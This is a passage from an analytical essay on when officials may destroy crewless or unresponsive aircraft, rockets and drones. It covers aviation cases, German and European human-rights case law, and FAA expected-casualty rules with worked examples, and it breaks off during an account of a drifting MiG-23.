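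On 25 October 1999 a Learjet left Orlando for Dallas with the golfer Payne Stewart, three other passengers and two pilots. Controllers lost contact within minutes. The jet flew on for nearly four hours, until its fuel ran out and it crashed in a field in South Dakota. Fighter pilots who flew alongside saw frosted or fogged windows and no movement. US investigators concluded that the crew had lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, but could not determine why the cabin had lost pressure.

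The US Air Force denied that it had ever considered shooting the Learjet down. Canada's prime minister at the time, Jean Chrétien, wrote in his memoirs that he had authorised his own air force to do so if the jet entered Canadian airspace without making contact. Nobody suspected any of the six people aboard of an attack. The jet crashed before it reached Canada.

The crash of Helios Airways flight 522 shows how much a fighter pilot can fail to see. The Boeing 737 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens on 14 August 2005 with 121 people aboard and its pressurisation control set to manual. Most of those aboard lost consciousness during the climb. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens, where it circled. Two Greek F-16s intercepted it, and one of the pilots saw the first officer slumped over and the captain's seat empty. About twenty-five minutes after the fighters arrived, Andreas Prodromou, a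 flight attendant with a pilot's licence, entered the cockpit and sat down at the controls. The first engine ran out of fuel almost at once, and the aircraft crashed into a hillside north-east of Athens, killing everyone aboard.

The fighters did not fire. The accident report concentrates on the cause of the crash, and it is less clear what authority ministers considered giving the F-16 pilots. If someone had ordered them to fire on the assumption that everyone aboard was dead or beyond help, that assumption would have been wrong. Prodromou was conscious, and post-mortem examinations indicated that passengers were still alive when the aircraft hit the ground.

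On 4 June 2023 a Cessna Citation with a pilot and three passengers flew from Tennessee to Long Island, turned round without contacting anyone and passed over Washington at 34,000 feet. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, sent F-16s and authorised them to fly at supersonic speed, and the jets caused a sonic boom across the capital. The F-16 pilots fired flares to get the Cessna pilot's attention. NORAD did not shoot the aircraft down, and it crashed in wooded mountains in Virginia, killing all four people aboard.

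In all three cases, the fighters followed the aircraft until it came down, and nobody on the ground died. The cases show that a high, steady autopilot flight gives officials time that a hijacking does not. Controllers can keep other traffic away, and engineers can use the aircraft's heading and fuel to estimate where it will come down. But three cases cannot show that waiting is generally safe, because each aircraft could have come down in a town.

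The reasoning of the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment fully protects an unconscious crew, because its exception for attackers depends on their own choices and unconscious people make none. The case would change if officials knew that everyone aboard was dead, though nobody in a fighter beside the Helios aircraft could have been sure of that. The court noted that respect for a person's dignity continues after death, but it objected to the shootdown because the state would be killing people. Destroying an aircraft that carries only bodies would kill nobody aboard, and saving people below would be a strong reason to do it.

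### Destruct charges on crewed rockets

Engineers have fitted explosives to rockets meant to carry people. The Space Shuttle had destruct charges on its two solid-fuel boosters and, for much of the programme, on its external fuel tank, but not on the orbiter, where the crew sat. An Air Force safety officer at Cape Canaveral, rather than NASA, had the authority to fire them if the vehicle crossed limits set before launch. The officer had to send one command to arm the charges, which also lit a warning light in front of the commander and pilot, and a second to detonate them.

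The warning light was of very little use to the Shuttle's crew. The orbiter could not safely separate during the two minutes or so that the boosters burned, and only the first few test flights had ejection seats. Detonation during that time would almost certainly have killed everyone aboard.

An officer used the system once in 135 flights, on 28 January 1986. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its two boosters flew on out of control. The safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. The cabin with its seven astronauts had already separated and was falling, so the order did not kill them, but it could have if the boosters had still been attached.

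When a crew rides in a capsule on top of a rocket, designers can arrange for the capsule to escape before the rocket is destroyed. In Project Mercury, the first American crewed space programme, they built in a delay of about three seconds between the abort signal and the explosion. On Apollo, the safety officer's first command would have shut down the engines, so that the astronauts had a chance to get clear before a second command blew open the fuel tanks. The rocket for the crewed Artemis flights to the Moon has explosive charges on its core stage and both boosters, and a small rocket-powered tower can pull the crew's capsule away in an emergency.

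A longer delay before destroying the rocket is safer for the crew but more dangerous for people below, especially with solid-fuel boosters, which cannot be switched off. Even if the crew escapes the rocket, they may not survive. In 2009 Air Force safety analysts studied Ares I, a crewed rocket that NASA later cancelled. They concluded that a capsule escaping between roughly 30 and 60 seconds after launch would fall among burning fragments of propellant hot enough to melt its parachutes. NASA disputed the analysis. The disagreement matters for consent because astronauts who trust the escape system are accepting a smaller risk than those who think it may fail.

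### Whether astronauts' consent makes a difference

Astronauts volunteer, train for years and know about the explosive charges, so their consent is real, unlike that of airline passengers, which the German judges dismissed as a fiction. Since 2004, US law has required operators of commercial spaceflights to warn paying participants in writing of the risks, including that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for them, and to obtain their written consent.

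This answers the objection about fiction. It also weakens the complaint that the state decides "unilaterally" whether people live, since the crew accepted the rule before launch. Astronauts also resemble Jeff McMahan's careful driver, because they chose an activity that they knew might endanger others. The people under the flight path made no such choice, so it seems fair for the crew to bear more of the danger.

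Consent may still be insufficient under German law. The peep-show ruling treated the dancer's dignity as something she could not waive, and German criminal law punishes killing even when the victim earnestly asks for it. A defender of the destruct charges would have to argue that the astronauts' agreement to a rule carrying a small risk of death differs from a request to be killed. That distinction is reasonable while the vehicle is on the launch pad, but harder to accept when an officer is about to fire the charges with seven identifiable people in the cabin. The consent also covers only what the rule allows, so an officer who fired early or outside the agreed limits could not rely on it.

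Adding a paragraph to its booking app would not get an air taxi company the kind of consent that astronauts give. Few customers would read it, some passengers would be children, and a commuter with no other practical way to get to work would be much less free to refuse than an astronaut. The paragraph could at most make passengers aware of the danger, which the company and its regulators would still be responsible for reducing.

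### The German rules for driverless cars

Designers of driverless cars have to decide in advance how a vehicle should behave when every option may hurt someone. In 2017 a German ethics commission, appointed by the transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, issued twenty rules on the subject. The rules put human life above property and animals. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and weighing victims against one another.

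The commission said in its ninth rule that general programming to reduce the number of people hurt may be justifiable. It explained that such programming can be acceptable if it lowers the risk for every road user equally, before anyone knows who the victim will be. This reasoning is close to the argument that shootdowns are justified because people would agree to them in advance. The commission still held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several others, but it said it had not reached full agreement on cases where all of those people are already in immediate danger.

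The same rule adds that those who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who played no part in it. A car may not swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its passengers. Applied to an air taxi, the rule would prohibit an emergency landing in a crowded playground, even if the softer ground there would better protect the passengers.

The rules were only recommendations, but parts later became law. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The act does not repeat the commission's general ban on offsetting victims against one another, so it leaves open whether a manufacturer may program a car to hit one person instead of two. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated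 vehicles also bars weighing lives by personal characteristics, and forbids manufacturers to put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside.

These laws govern how a vehicle chooses its path, and they don't permit anyone to destroy one with passengers in it. A similar rule for aircraft could require the software to keep a list of safe landing places within reach and head for one as soon as a fault appears. Passengers might face a rougher landing in a river or an empty field, but they would be more likely to survive than if a fighter pilot had to decide whether to shoot the aircraft down.

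## Last resort and proportionality

An official who has the power to destroy an empty drone may still break the law by using that power too early or by causing too much harm to other people. The requirement of last resort, which lawyers usually call necessity, rules out a measure if a milder one would avert the danger equally well. Proportionality also rules out a measure whose harm would outweigh the harm it averts.

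A measure can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. Suppose a faulty delivery robot is scraping along a row of parked cars, and police officers can stop it only by shooting at it in a crowded street. Shooting is their last resort, but it is disproportionate because it endangers people to protect the cars' paintwork. Now suppose a drone is heading for a school, and its operator can still land it in a field by remote command. Destroying the drone with a missile would be proportionate because it would do far less harm than a crash into the school, but it would not be a last resort.

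Courts do not always distinguish last resort from proportionality. *The Rogue Civil Airliner and International Human Rights Law* (2011), an article on hijacked aircraft, observes that the European Court of Human Rights uses "absolute necessity" and "strict proportionality" interchangeably, while Philip Alston, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, separates them. Judges who merge the two may stop after finding that nothing milder would have worked, without considering whether the danger was serious enough to justify the force.

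### The four steps in German constitutional law

German courts use four steps to review a state measure that interferes with a basic right:

1. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve the aim.
3. It must be necessary, meaning that no equally effective measure would interfere less.
4. It must be proportionate in the strict sense, meaning that the interference is not excessive when weighed against the interests it protects.

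In its 2006 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court applied these steps to shooting down an aircraft with only attackers aboard. It found that saving lives on the ground was a weighty enough aim to justify even killing. To be suitable, a shot only had to be something that might help in some cases. On necessity, the judges largely deferred to parliament, which had already passed many other precautions, such as airport screening, and had assumed from experience that none of them gave complete protection.

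Proportionality took more argument. A shootdown is a very serious interference because it almost certainly kills everyone aboard. But the attackers had created the need for it and could end that need at any time by giving up their plan, whereas the people in the target area usually could not escape. The state also had to protect people who might be under the wreckage. On the evidence before the court, the air force should not fire if debris was certain to hurt or kill people in a densely populated area. The judges treated this as a question for each decision to fire rather than a defect in the statute.

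The court also found force against unmanned aircraft proportionate. The balance is simpler with an empty drone because nobody aboard can die, so the main concern is the people under the flight path. The judgment is of limited help to officials in assessing the risk to them, because the court mentions only harm that is certain to occur, and harm from a drone's debris is usually uncertain.

Under the third step, a milder measure rules out a harsher one only if it is equally effective. Waiting for a control link to recover is milder than firing, but it is not equally effective if the link may never come back.

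### "Absolutely necessary" force

Article 2(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights permits force that results in death only if it is "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending a person from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and lawfully putting down a riot or insurrection. The rule covers unintended deaths as well as deliberate killing.

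The European Court set out how it applies this rule in *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988 the British authorities expected the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, to bomb a military ceremony in Gibraltar. They sent soldiers of the SAS, a special forces unit, to help the local police arrest three suspects. On 6 March the suspects entered Gibraltar, and one parked a car near the site of the ceremony. A bomb-disposal adviser looked at the car from outside, thought its aerial was out of place and reported a suspect car bomb. The soldiers said they took this to mean that the car definitely held a bomb. They believed that any of the three suspects could set it off by pressing a button. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers shot them dead. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

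By ten votes to nine, the Court found a breach of Article 2 and faulted the people who had planned and controlled the operation. They had let the suspects cross the border when they could have arrested them there, had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence, and had passed working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties. These errors were more dangerous because the soldiers were trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead. The Court did not fault the soldiers themselves, because force may be justified if it rests on an honest belief, held for good reasons, that turns out to be wrong.

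The nine dissenting judges warned against hindsight, since the authorities had to plan with incomplete information. That warning is fair in general but less convincing about the car, because the adviser's report showed only that he could not rule out a bomb, and his superiors knew or could have found out how little he had seen. Uncertainty can easily be lost in the same way with a drone. An operator reports that she has lost contact, and two telephone calls later an officer hears that the machine is out of control and about to hit a town.

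*Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) concerned a hostage rescue that killed many of the hostages. On 23 October 2002, more than forty Chechen separatists took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. They rigged the building with explosives and placed eighteen suicide bombers among the audience. Early on the third morning, security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation and then stormed the hall. They freed more than 730 hostages. Investigators counted 129 dead, 125 of them from causes other than bullet wounds.

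The European Court of Human Rights applied different standards to different parts of the operation. It allowed the authorities some latitude over the decision to storm, since they had little time and no control inside the building. The Court found no breach in that decision, given the "real, serious and immediate risk of mass human losses". It also found no breach in the decision to use gas, which was dangerous but left the hostages a high chance of survival. The judges contrasted the hostages with the passengers in the German aircraft case, whose situation was hopeless.

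The Court found that the rescue outside the theatre did breach Article 2, reasoning that "the more predictable a hazard, the greater the obligation to protect against it". The authorities had about two days to prepare and controlled the streets, but they planned for blast and gunshot wounds and told the medics about the gas far too late. Most of the unconscious hostages lay in the gas for more than an hour without treatment, and one hospital received 213 victims within thirty minutes.

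That principle is demanding for drones because a lost control link is one of their most predictable faults. A government that allows heavy drones to fly over towns cannot plausibly claim to be surprised by the first lost link. It should already know whom to call and what can bring the drone down safely.

The choice of weapon also matters. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia*, a 2017 judgment on the school siege at Beslan, the Court accepted the decision to use lethal force but found a breach in how the security forces used it, including their use of indiscriminate weapons such as a tank cannon. The unguided rockets fired over Palmdale in 1956 would raise a similar objection today.

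All three cases involved attackers, and it is uncertain how Article 2(2) applies when there are none. In *Finogenov* the Court repeated that only the listed purposes can justify force, and preventing an accident is not among them. A fault in a drone's receiver is not unlawful violence in the ordinary sense. If the police shoot the drone down and the wreckage kills a passer-by, the government would have to argue for a broad reading of "violence", or ask the Court to assess the death under the less strict duty to protect life.

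The second course is more natural. According to its guide on Article 2, the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect to industrial disasters and, in one case, to a tree that killed a man at a health resort. But it would be odd if the state faced a looser standard merely because nobody was attacking, when the walker is as innocent as the victim of any police shooting. It would be better to accept accidents as a ground for force and keep the strict review of planning that *McCann* established.

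### Excessive harm in armed conflict

Forces that attack a military target in an armed conflict must follow the rule of proportionality, but they need not treat the attack as a last resort. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) explains that the rule is customary law in both international and internal conflicts, so it also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

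The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality*, a paper on cyber operations, defines a military advantage as "concrete" only if the planners are sufficiently certain of a real gain, and "direct" only if it follows closely from the attack. Purely political, economic, social or moral gains do not count. Lawyers assess the expected harm from the position of a reasonable commander using the information available at the time in good faith, and forces must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the harm will be excessive. Chatham House (2018), the London policy institute, distinguishes whether the attack would cause the harm from whether the planners could have expected it.

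According to another ICRC report, incidental harm that is not "excessive" is lawful only if the attackers also took all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it.

This test is hard to apply because commanders have to balance civilian harm against military advantage, which, according to Diakonia's *The principle of proportionality*, have little relevance to each other. For example, nobody can say how many civilian deaths destroying a radar station would justify. In a typical police case, by contrast, officials compare the lives they may take with the lives they may save. "Excessive" does not mean "greater", so a commander may lawfully cause considerable civilian harm for a large military gain, even if the attack saves no civilians.

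### The ladder of milder measures

To stop a drone, officials can issue warnings, divert it, jam its radio or navigation signals, take over its controls, disable it or destroy it, roughly in order of increasing severity. The German Aviation Security Act sets out a similar sequence of diversion, threats and warning shots, but these measures work mainly by changing a pilot's mind.

A faulty machine has no pilot to persuade, so the lower rungs mostly fail:

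- **Warning.** The drone cannot obey, though a call to its operator may reveal what has failed. The rules issued to the SAS in Gibraltar allowed soldiers to fire without warning if giving one was "clearly impracticable", and that describes a drone with a dead receiver.
- **Diverting.** A fighter that rocks its wings beside the drone achieves nothing. Physical diversion can work. In 1944 some British pilots brought down V-1 flying bombs short of London by tipping them over with a wing.
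- **Jamming.** Many drones respond to a lost control signal by hovering, landing or flying home. If the signal has already gone and the drone has done none of these, jamming that signal will not help. Jamming its satellite navigation may remove the only thing that keeps it on a predictable course.
- **Taking control.** This depends on where the fault is. If the operator's transmitter has failed, another transmitter may work, but if the drone's receiver has failed, no command will get through. The Navy did not know which had failed on the Hellcat.

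Officials can disable or destroy a system that no longer responds to commands, unless the only way to disable it is a kill switch that depends on a failed radio. They may therefore reach the last resort sooner in a malfunction than in a hijacking. They should still phone for a diagnosis first, since it can make a milder measure possible again.

The usual ladder also ranks measures by their effect on the machine. When nobody is aboard, officials should instead rank them by the danger to people. Jamming that drops a heavy drone into a shopping street is more dangerous than a missile that destroys it over a ploughed field. Officials should also consider measures that protect people without acting against the machine, such as closing roads, clearing the airspace and telling residents to shelter. The German statute listed only measures against the aircraft, although the police in Frankfurt had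 cleared the city centre in 2003.

### A cargo drone with forty minutes of fuel

Suppose a 600-kilogram cargo drone loses its control link in peacetime. It is flying at 90 kilometres an hour towards a town thirty kilometres away, so it will arrive in twenty minutes. It has enough fuel for forty. Until it reaches the town, it will be over farmland with very few houses. If it holds its course, it will cross the town in about four minutes and come down in open country beyond, but nobody knows whether it will do that or instead circle or descend. The police have an interceptor that can bring it down and the legal authority to use it.

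After five minutes, with nobody beneath the drone, the German test probably forbids firing. The operator wants to try a second transmitter, which will take a few minutes, and the police can still fire over farmland if that fails. Waiting with the interceptor ready is milder than firing at once and very nearly as effective. After twelve or fifteen minutes, waiting is much less effective because the drone will soon leave the farmland. From then on the police may fire, and the loss of one drone weighs little against a danger to the town.

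A shot over an empty field endangers no one's life, so under the European Convention the police have to justify only the damage to property. If the risk to the townspeople is real and immediate, failing to fire at minute fifteen could itself breach the duty to protect them under Article 2.

The law of armed conflict gives no authority to destroy the drone at any stage, because there is no armed conflict and a civilian cargo drone is not a military target. In a war, soldiers could shoot down an enemy supply drone over the fields in the first minute, without trying the second transmitter.

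The answers differ most once the drone is over the houses. Under the German test, a shot may no longer be suitable, since it would turn a possible crash in the town into a certain one. It might still be lawful if the drone were already falling towards a crowd and the shot would break it into less dangerous pieces. The European Court would apply its strict standard to any death, and would also examine how the police had acted in the previous twenty minutes. Police who let the drone cross thirty kilometres of farmland while they argued would be in much the same position as the planners in *McCann*, who let the suspects cross the border and then had to confront them in a town.

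A commander could fire at the enemy supply drone over the town if the expected civilian harm was not excessive compared with the military value of the cargo. The safety of the townspeople would not clearly count in favour of firing, because a purely social or moral gain is not a military advantage. Dropping the same wreckage on the same street could therefore be lawful with one drone but not with another.

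### How sure officials must be, and how long they should wait

None of the three bodies of law sets the required probability as a percentage. Under German police law, the greater the possible harm, the lower the required probability. According to its guide, the European Court of Human Rights described a real and imminent risk in a recent climate case as a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life" that is close in time to the harm. The Court also treats a competent assessment of the risk as part of the duty to protect. An official who had time to ask the operator where the drone was programmed to go, but did not ask, could not excuse a wrong guess by citing lack of time.

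Waiting gives officials a chance to learn more, and the fault may clear. The American Reaper in Afghanistan regained its link shortly after the missile hit. The benefit of waiting depends on whether anyone is aboard. If a drone is empty, a recovered link saves the owner's property and spares people below a small risk from debris. If there are passengers, it may save their lives, so officials should accept more risk to wait.

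The risk of waiting can rise suddenly. In the cargo drone example, waiting for the first ten minutes adds almost no risk, but a delay from minute nineteen to minute twenty-one removes the only safe place to fire. Officials should work backwards from the last safe moment to fire, and allow time for a second attempt because the first may miss, as every rocket fired by the Palmdale crews did. If passing on the order takes two minutes and each attempt takes three, they must decide by minute twelve.

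Two rulings of the European Court of Human Rights support acting while a safer option still exists, so a last resort need not come last in time. In *Finogenov*, the hostages' families argued that the danger was not imminent and that the authorities should have kept negotiating. The court disagreed, partly because the talks had brought no visible success and the hostages were getting weaker. In *McCann*, the British government said that it might not have had enough evidence to hold the suspects if it had arrested them at the border, but the court found that the danger to the population outweighed that concern.

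The argument that a system must be destroyed now because this is the last chance is open to abuse, since an impatient official can say that at almost any moment. She should have to name the option that will be lost and when. A specific warning that the aircraft can't be brought down over farmland after minute twenty is a much stronger reason to act than a general sense that things are getting worse.

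### Weighing expected harm

Many people would decide such cases by comparing expected casualties. Suppose the cargo drone, if left alone, has a 5 per cent chance of crashing in the town, and such a crash would kill two people on average. Leaving it alone then results in 0.1 expected deaths (0.05 × 2). If a shot over the fields has a one in a thousand chance of killing one person, it results in 0.001 expected deaths, a hundredth as many. A shot over the town that makes the crash certain results in two expected deaths, twenty times as many as doing nothing.

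This method has the advantage of counting everyone's life equally, wherever they are, and including deaths that result from not firing as well as from firing. It also shows why officials need not be certain that an empty machine will cause harm before they destroy it. If they shot down twenty such drones over farmland, on average nineteen would have been harmless. Most people would accept losing those nineteen to prevent one crash and save two lives.

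The objection is that comparing expected deaths would also justify killing someone on a guess. Suppose the only possible shot will almost certainly kill a farmer, and the drone has a 1 per cent chance of killing two hundred people in a stadium. The expected deaths are about one if the police fire and two if they do not, so the method favours firing. Yet in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, the police would kill the farmer to prevent deaths that would not have happened. The 1 per cent estimate is also uncertain. If the true figure is 0.4 per cent, the expected deaths from holding fire fall to 0.8 and the method favours holding fire, but nobody can tell 1 per cent from 0.4 per cent in ten minutes.

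Experience supports the objection. In Gibraltar, the suspects did plan to attack, but all the other crucial assumptions turned out to be false, although each had been a reasonable hypothesis. The German pilots' association expected a minister to overreact in the same way when deciding about an airliner on vague reports.

*The Rogue Civil Airliner and International Human Rights Law* proposes a narrower rule. Officials could weigh innocent lives against one another, in a separate test of "proportionality of effects", but only if every option would kill innocent people. This would protect the farmer, since holding fire would probably kill nobody. But officials dealing with a malfunction rarely know that every option would kill innocent people, so the test would almost never apply. If they needed only to think it likely, they would again be relying on a guess, this time to decide whether the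 test applies.

The objection has little force where a shot endangers only property or spreads a very small risk over many people. Expected harm is the best guide available in those cases, and in every case it helps rule out shots that would do more harm than they prevent. But it should not be enough to justify a shot that will probably kill someone. If Philippa Foot is right that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue, officials need strong evidence that people will die if they hold fire before they take such a shot. A small chance of many deaths does not meet that standard. Officials who follow this rule will sometimes hold fire to spare the farmer, and the drone will hit the stadium.

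## People on the ground: falling debris and automatic destruction

Officials who want to weigh expected deaths need to estimate how many people wreckage would hit. Rocket engineers have a method for this, because a failed launch can drop tonnes of metal and burning fuel on bystanders. In the United States, the method is part of the law. Commercial launches need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026), all launch and re-entry licensing has come under one set of rules, Part 450 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

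### The casualty formula

The FAA's *Expected Casualty Calculations for Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Missions* (2000), a guide for launch companies, gives the basic formula:

expected casualties = probability × casualty area × population density

The probability is the chance that a particular failure happens. The casualty area is the area in which debris would kill or seriously injure anyone standing in the open. Engineers do this calculation for every failure they can foresee and add up the results. If each launch had 0.0001 expected casualties, ten thousand launches would kill or seriously injure one person on average.

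The casualty area is larger than the debris. For a piece that falls straight down, the FAA defines it as a circle whose radius is that of the piece plus one foot, the assumed radius of a person. Breaking up a machine can therefore increase the danger. A piece with a cross-section of 1 m² has a casualty area of about 2.4 m². If it breaks into ten pieces of 0.1 m² each, their casualty areas total about 7.3 m².

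Destroying a machine in the air shrinks the endangered area on the ground only if the pieces become too light to hurt anyone, or if it gets rid of fuel that would otherwise explode on impact. The second condition often holds for rockets. Wilde (2019) explains in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* that a rocket that lands intact with a lot of propellant generally explodes and endangers a much larger area than inert debris would. A small battery-powered drone carries no such fuel, so shooting it to pieces may not reduce the danger to people below.

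Population density often affects the risk from falling debris more than anything else. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003, searchers recovered about 90,000 pieces, yet nobody on the ground was hurt. Wilde reports that a study for the accident investigators estimated about a one in five chance of at least one casualty, because the debris fell where about 85 people lived per square mile. If the shuttle had broken up over Houston one orbit later, the chance would have been between 89 and 98 per cent.

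### The American limits

The online edition of the federal code, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, sets these limits for each launch:

| What the rule limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Expected casualties among the public as a whole | 0.0001 |
| Chance that any one member of the public becomes a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected casualties if a foreseeable failure does happen, unless the company takes further precautions | 0.001 |

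The limits are looser for workers at neighbouring launch sites. People aboard the rocket do not count as members of the public, so the calculation excludes the risk to a crew.

The individual limit prevents a company from putting most of the risk on a few people. Without it, a launch could meet the collective limit while exposing one farmer to a hundred times the risk the individual limit allows.

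The last limit in the table is on conditional expected casualties, the number of casualties expected assuming the failure has happened. Suppose a rocket has a one in 100,000 chance of falling on a crowd and injuring five people. Its expected casualties are 0.00005, half the collective limit, so that limit alone would allow the launch, but its conditional expected casualties are five.

If the conditional figure is above 0.001, the company must either be able to end the flight in an emergency or show that the vehicle has an excellent reliability record. If the figure is above 0.01, a flight termination system must meet the strictest standard, which the FAA's guidance equates with working 99.9 per cent of the time.

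The conditional figure is the relevant one for a drone that is already out of control. Most launches meet the collective limit partly because serious failures are unlikely, but that low probability no longer applies once a drone has failed.

The rules also determine when a flight must end. Before launch, the company sets flight safety limits, many of which are lines on a map. The termination system must end the flight if reliable data show that the rocket has crossed a limit. It must also do so if tracking fails and the rocket might cross a limit undetected, or if the system is about to stop working and the rocket could still cross one.

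Companies must set the limits so that ending a flight does not put the public at greater risk than letting it continue. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) assumes that every abort drops some dangerous debris. If destroying an errant rocket would be riskier than letting it fly, the company must let it continue at least until it reaches a place where destroying it would reduce the risk. This lets engineers calculate in advance the comparison of harms that proportionality requires.

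### How regulators chose the numbers

The collective limit came from the US Air Force, which had long allowed 0.00003 expected casualties for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, it replaced these with a combined limit of 0.0001. NASA adopted the same figure that year, and the FAA followed in 2016.

The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) records objections from both sides. The rocket company Blue Origin wanted a limit ten times higher, because the government had sometimes waived its own limit to that extent. The FAA replied that too few flights had taken place at that level of risk to justify the higher limit. ACTA, a risk analysis firm, thought the new rule too loose because the FAA had expressed the limit to one significant figure. An estimate of 0.000149 would round down to 0.0001 and pass,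 which in ACTA's view raised the real limit by half.

The FAA answered that nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough for that difference to be meaningful. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches when engineers assessed it for a mission to the Moon, and valid methods still gave failure probabilities from under 2 per cent to over 4 per cent. The FAA is right about the precision, but uncertainty is a reason to leave a margin of safety, and rounding down uses up part of that margin.

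According to Wilde, no American space launch had injured a member of the public by 2019. This record is reassuring, but it cannot settle the argument, because 5,000 launches at 0.0001 expected casualties each would produce only half a casualty on average. A clean record would be unsurprising even if the true risk were somewhat above the limit.

The FAA used aircraft as a benchmark for the conditional limits. In 1949 the Secretary of Defense assured Congress that missile tests at what became Cape Canaveral would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead". The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) reports that 12,644 small aircraft in the United States had fatal accidents between 1982 and 2019, and that 117 of those accidents killed someone on the ground. That is about one in a hundred, which matches the threshold of 0.01. Wilde adds that American rules for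 storing explosives use a similar threshold.

Aircraft are a sensible benchmark because they also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. But people who accept aircraft overhead have not necessarily accepted rockets, and each new source of danger adds to the total risk. Most people also benefit more from aviation than from a satellite launch. The benchmark shows that a limit does not allow an unusually high risk, but it does not show that the people underneath have reason to accept that limit.

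### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A drone has lost its control link and is crossing farmland, where 20 people live per square kilometre, towards a town with 4,000 per square kilometre. If the police shoot it down, the pieces will have a total casualty area of 20 m². If it crashes whole, burning fuel and sliding wreckage will increase that area to 60 m². If it is left alone, it has a 10 per cent chance of crashing in the town and will otherwise come down in an unoccupied area.

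| Choice | Sum | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot over the farmland | 0.00002 km² × 20 | 0.0004 |
| Shoot over the town | 0.00002 km² × 4,000 | 0.08 |
| Leave it alone | 0.1 × 0.00006 km² × 4,000 | 0.024 |

The police should therefore shoot over the farmland but not over the town. Compared with doing nothing, shooting over the farmland cuts the risk to a sixtieth, while shooting over the town more than triples it.

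The result for the farmland is more secure than the result for the town. If experts can disagree by a factor of two about a rocket after 227 launches, the police could easily be wrong by a factor of four about a drone they first saw ten minutes ago. An error of that size would not change the answer over the farmland, but it could reverse the answer over the town. If the chance of a crash in the town were more than one in three, instead of one in ten, shooting would be the better choice even there. The decision over the town therefore depends partly on whether the police can see the drone coming down on the houses or only fear that it might.

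Part 450 does not apply to such a drone, but its thresholds give a sense of scale. The casualty figure for the shot over the farmland is below 0.001, the point at which a rocket company must take further precautions. The figure for the shot over the town is eight times the rules' 0.01 ceiling on casualties from a flight abort.

The formula also uses an average population density, although people are never spread evenly over the ground. Farmland with 20 people per square kilometre may include a busy road or a village fair. Buildings protect the people inside from light debris, which lowers the figure for the town, particularly at night. The formula does not include other aircraft. The FAA's guidance lets companies treat any fragment of one gram or more as a hazard to an aircraft, so the police would need to clear the airspace before firing.

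### When the interceptor misses

The example so far assumes that the weapon always hits and leaves nothing behind. Suppose instead that the police call in a fighter whose missile has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. If the missile misses, the drone flies on, and the missile falls on the same kind of ground and explodes, with a casualty area of 200 m².

| Source of risk | Over the farmland | Over the town |
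|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the drone after a hit | 0.0003 | 0.064 |
| Missile exploding on the ground after a miss | 0.0008 | 0.16 |
| Drone flying on after a miss | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| Total if the fighter fires | 0.006 | 0.23 |
| Total if nobody fires | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Firing over the farmland is still the better choice, but it now removes only three quarters of the risk. Firing over the town is nearly ten times as dangerous as doing nothing, and most of that danger comes from the missile.

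A missile can travel many kilometres after it misses. If the pilot fires over the farmland but towards the town, and a stray missile would land among the houses, the total risk rises to about 0.17, seven times the risk of leaving the drone alone. The pilot therefore has to consider where the missile will come down as well as what is beneath the drone. The crews over Palmdale in 1956 looked for empty country below them, but their rockets flew further and landed near people.

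On 10 September 2025, while allied fighters were shooting at Russian drones that had crossed into Poland overnight, a stray missile tore open the roof of a family home in the eastern village of Wyryki. No one was hurt. The authorities at first attributed the damage to a drone. About a week later, the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that a Polish F-16 had fired a missile whose guidance failed, and that its safety devices had kept the warhead from exploding. Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister in charge of the security services, then said that everything pointed to a missile from a Polish aircraft. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Russia was responsible.

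Tusk had a point about blame, since the missile would not have been fired without the incursion. But people deciding whether to fire next time need to know how often such missiles fail. If a government counts damage from its own weapons as damage from drones, its officials will overestimate the danger of holding fire and underestimate the danger of shooting. Designers can reduce the danger of shooting with devices like those that stopped this warhead from exploding. In the example above, a missile that landed without exploding might have a casualty area of a few square metres instead of 200.

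### The MiG that flew to Belgium

On 4 July 1989 a Soviet pilot, Nikolai Skuridin, took off from an airfield near Kołobrzeg in Poland in a MiG-23 fighter. Its engine lost power almost at once, and he ejected. The engine then recovered, and the empty MiG climbed away on autopilot, crossed East Germany and entered West German airspace.

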